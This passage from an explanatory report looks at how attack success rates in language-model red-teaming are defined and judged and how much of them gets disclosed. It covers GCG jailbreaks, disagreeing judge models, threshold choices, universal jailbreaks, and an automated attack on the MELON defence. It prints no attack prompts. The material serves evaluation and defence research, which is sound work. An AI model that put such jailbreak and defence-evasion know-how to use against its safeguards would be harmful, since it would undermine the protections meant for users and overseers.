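Even complete reports would not allow readers to rank models by attack success rate, because the phrase covers several different quantities. Suppose the publisher of the detective chatbot has 100 novels, and a red teamer asks about the murderer in each of them ten times. The chatbot names the murderer in 40 replies, which give away 25 of the novels. It drops a strong hint in another 60 replies. Together, the names and hints give away 50 novels. The publisher could truthfully report any of these rates:

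| What counts as success | Share of 1,000 attempts | Share of 100 novels |
|---|---|---|
| The murderer's name | 4% | 25% |
| The name or a strong hint | 10% | 50% |

Chouldechova and colleagues want developers to check that two rates measure the same thing before comparing them, because a rival publisher with a rate of 8% might have a better or worse chatbot.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* reviews 76 red-teaming papers, of which 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left the decision about what was harmful to the judge model. The paper also reports a test in which eight automatic judges scored the same replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3. For GCG attacks, the measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

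Two of the judges gave opposite results on which model was safer. HarmBench's classifier found successful attacks in 4.4% of Llama 2's replies and 1.9% of Llama 3's. OpenAI's moderation tool found 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. According to the human reader, the models were about equal, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews. The moderation tool flagged dozens of replies that the reader did not count, mostly refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

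The reported success rate also depends on the threshold for success. When one judge rated replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did. A developer could cut its reported rate by more than two thirds by changing this threshold, with no new training.

The human labels came from one person, and another reader might have labeled some replies differently. All eight judges gave the same label to 928 of the 1,040 GCG replies, nearly always marking the attack as failed. Because successes are rare, the disputed replies have a large effect on the measured success rate, and the same will be true of any well-defended model. Editing the model worked far better than GCG under every judge, so large differences can still be visible with a poorly chosen judge.

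Valid results for the same model can differ widely, as they do for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol refused 59% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in cybersecurity or any other area. OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards that surround the released product, whereas FAR.AI attacked the product itself. FAR.AI also counted a jailbreak as universal only if that single attack worked on more than 75% of the requests in an area.

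The GPT-6 Astra card says that attacker models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol's low score was partly due to the test's design. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, but some of that improvement may also be due to the design, because nobody had searched for prompts that defeat Astra in particular.

OpenAI took the useful precaution of drawing half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker model that had not supplied any training data. If Astra had only learned to recognise the style of its training attacks, it should have done badly on this half. This design is better than replaying attacks that Astra trained on, though Astra still has the advantage of being the newer model. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several messages and were kept out of training, and Astra did better than earlier models there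 too.

### Reasons for keeping attacks private

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A jailbreak that works on many requests is useful to criminals until the developer fixes it, and may still work on other companies' models afterward. Independent testers hold back material for similar reasons. FAR.AI published shortened examples and sent the full transcripts only to the companies affected. The UK institute does not disclose details of its most dangerous test tasks. OpenAI also cited competition when it withheld information about GPT-4's training.

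Publishing attacks can also ruin them as a test, because they may end up in training data. Because companies defend against widely circulated attacks, Timm and colleagues expected ones copied word for word from public sources to work poorly and wrote new versions based on the same ideas.

These reasons apply more to some omissions than to others. The number of red teamers, the hours they worked, the number of successful attacks in each round and the judge's error rate would not help an attacker. FAR.AI published its counts, margins of error and method of estimating costs while keeping the most dangerous material private. Anthropic likewise gave the number of successful attacks and queries for four generations of its filters. Most of the empty cells in the disclosure table could be filled in the same way.

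Developers disclose little about the methods and results of their tests of whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks the risk of spreading hazardous information is unlikely to fully explain this. Its criticism is about tests of what models can do, not red-team data, but the argument is at least as strong for red-team data on swearing, insults or fake reviews, where the attacks themselves pose little danger.

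Nasr and colleagues defend publishing attack methods because they think secrecy would leave developers relying on defences that only appear to work. They ask researchers who propose a defence to release the code and make it easy for others to test attacks against it. They also recommend that companies tell their human red teamers how the defences work. In their tests, the automated attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without information about the design and 95% of the time with it. A developer that tests only with uninformed attackers may therefore overestimate how well its system will resist attacks once the details leak.

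Davies's team has worked confidentially with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its filters, reporting the attacks it found so that the companies could fix them. As a compromise, a developer could give such a team the first and last checkpoints of a red-team cycle, with the filters off, and let it publish the two attack success rates but not the attacks. Outsiders could then see how much harder the training made the model to attack, which they currently cannot. The testers would have to be allowed to name the model. The fortyfold improvement in the institute's report involves two anonymous systems, so the public cannot use it to check any company's claims.

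Testers would also need to agree on what to measure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no accepted way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard, under which no known or easily discovered version of its 67 techniques should reliably produce dangerous help. Any competent tester could check a failure, and the developer could not dismiss it by citing a different definition of success, though passing would not prove that a model is secure.
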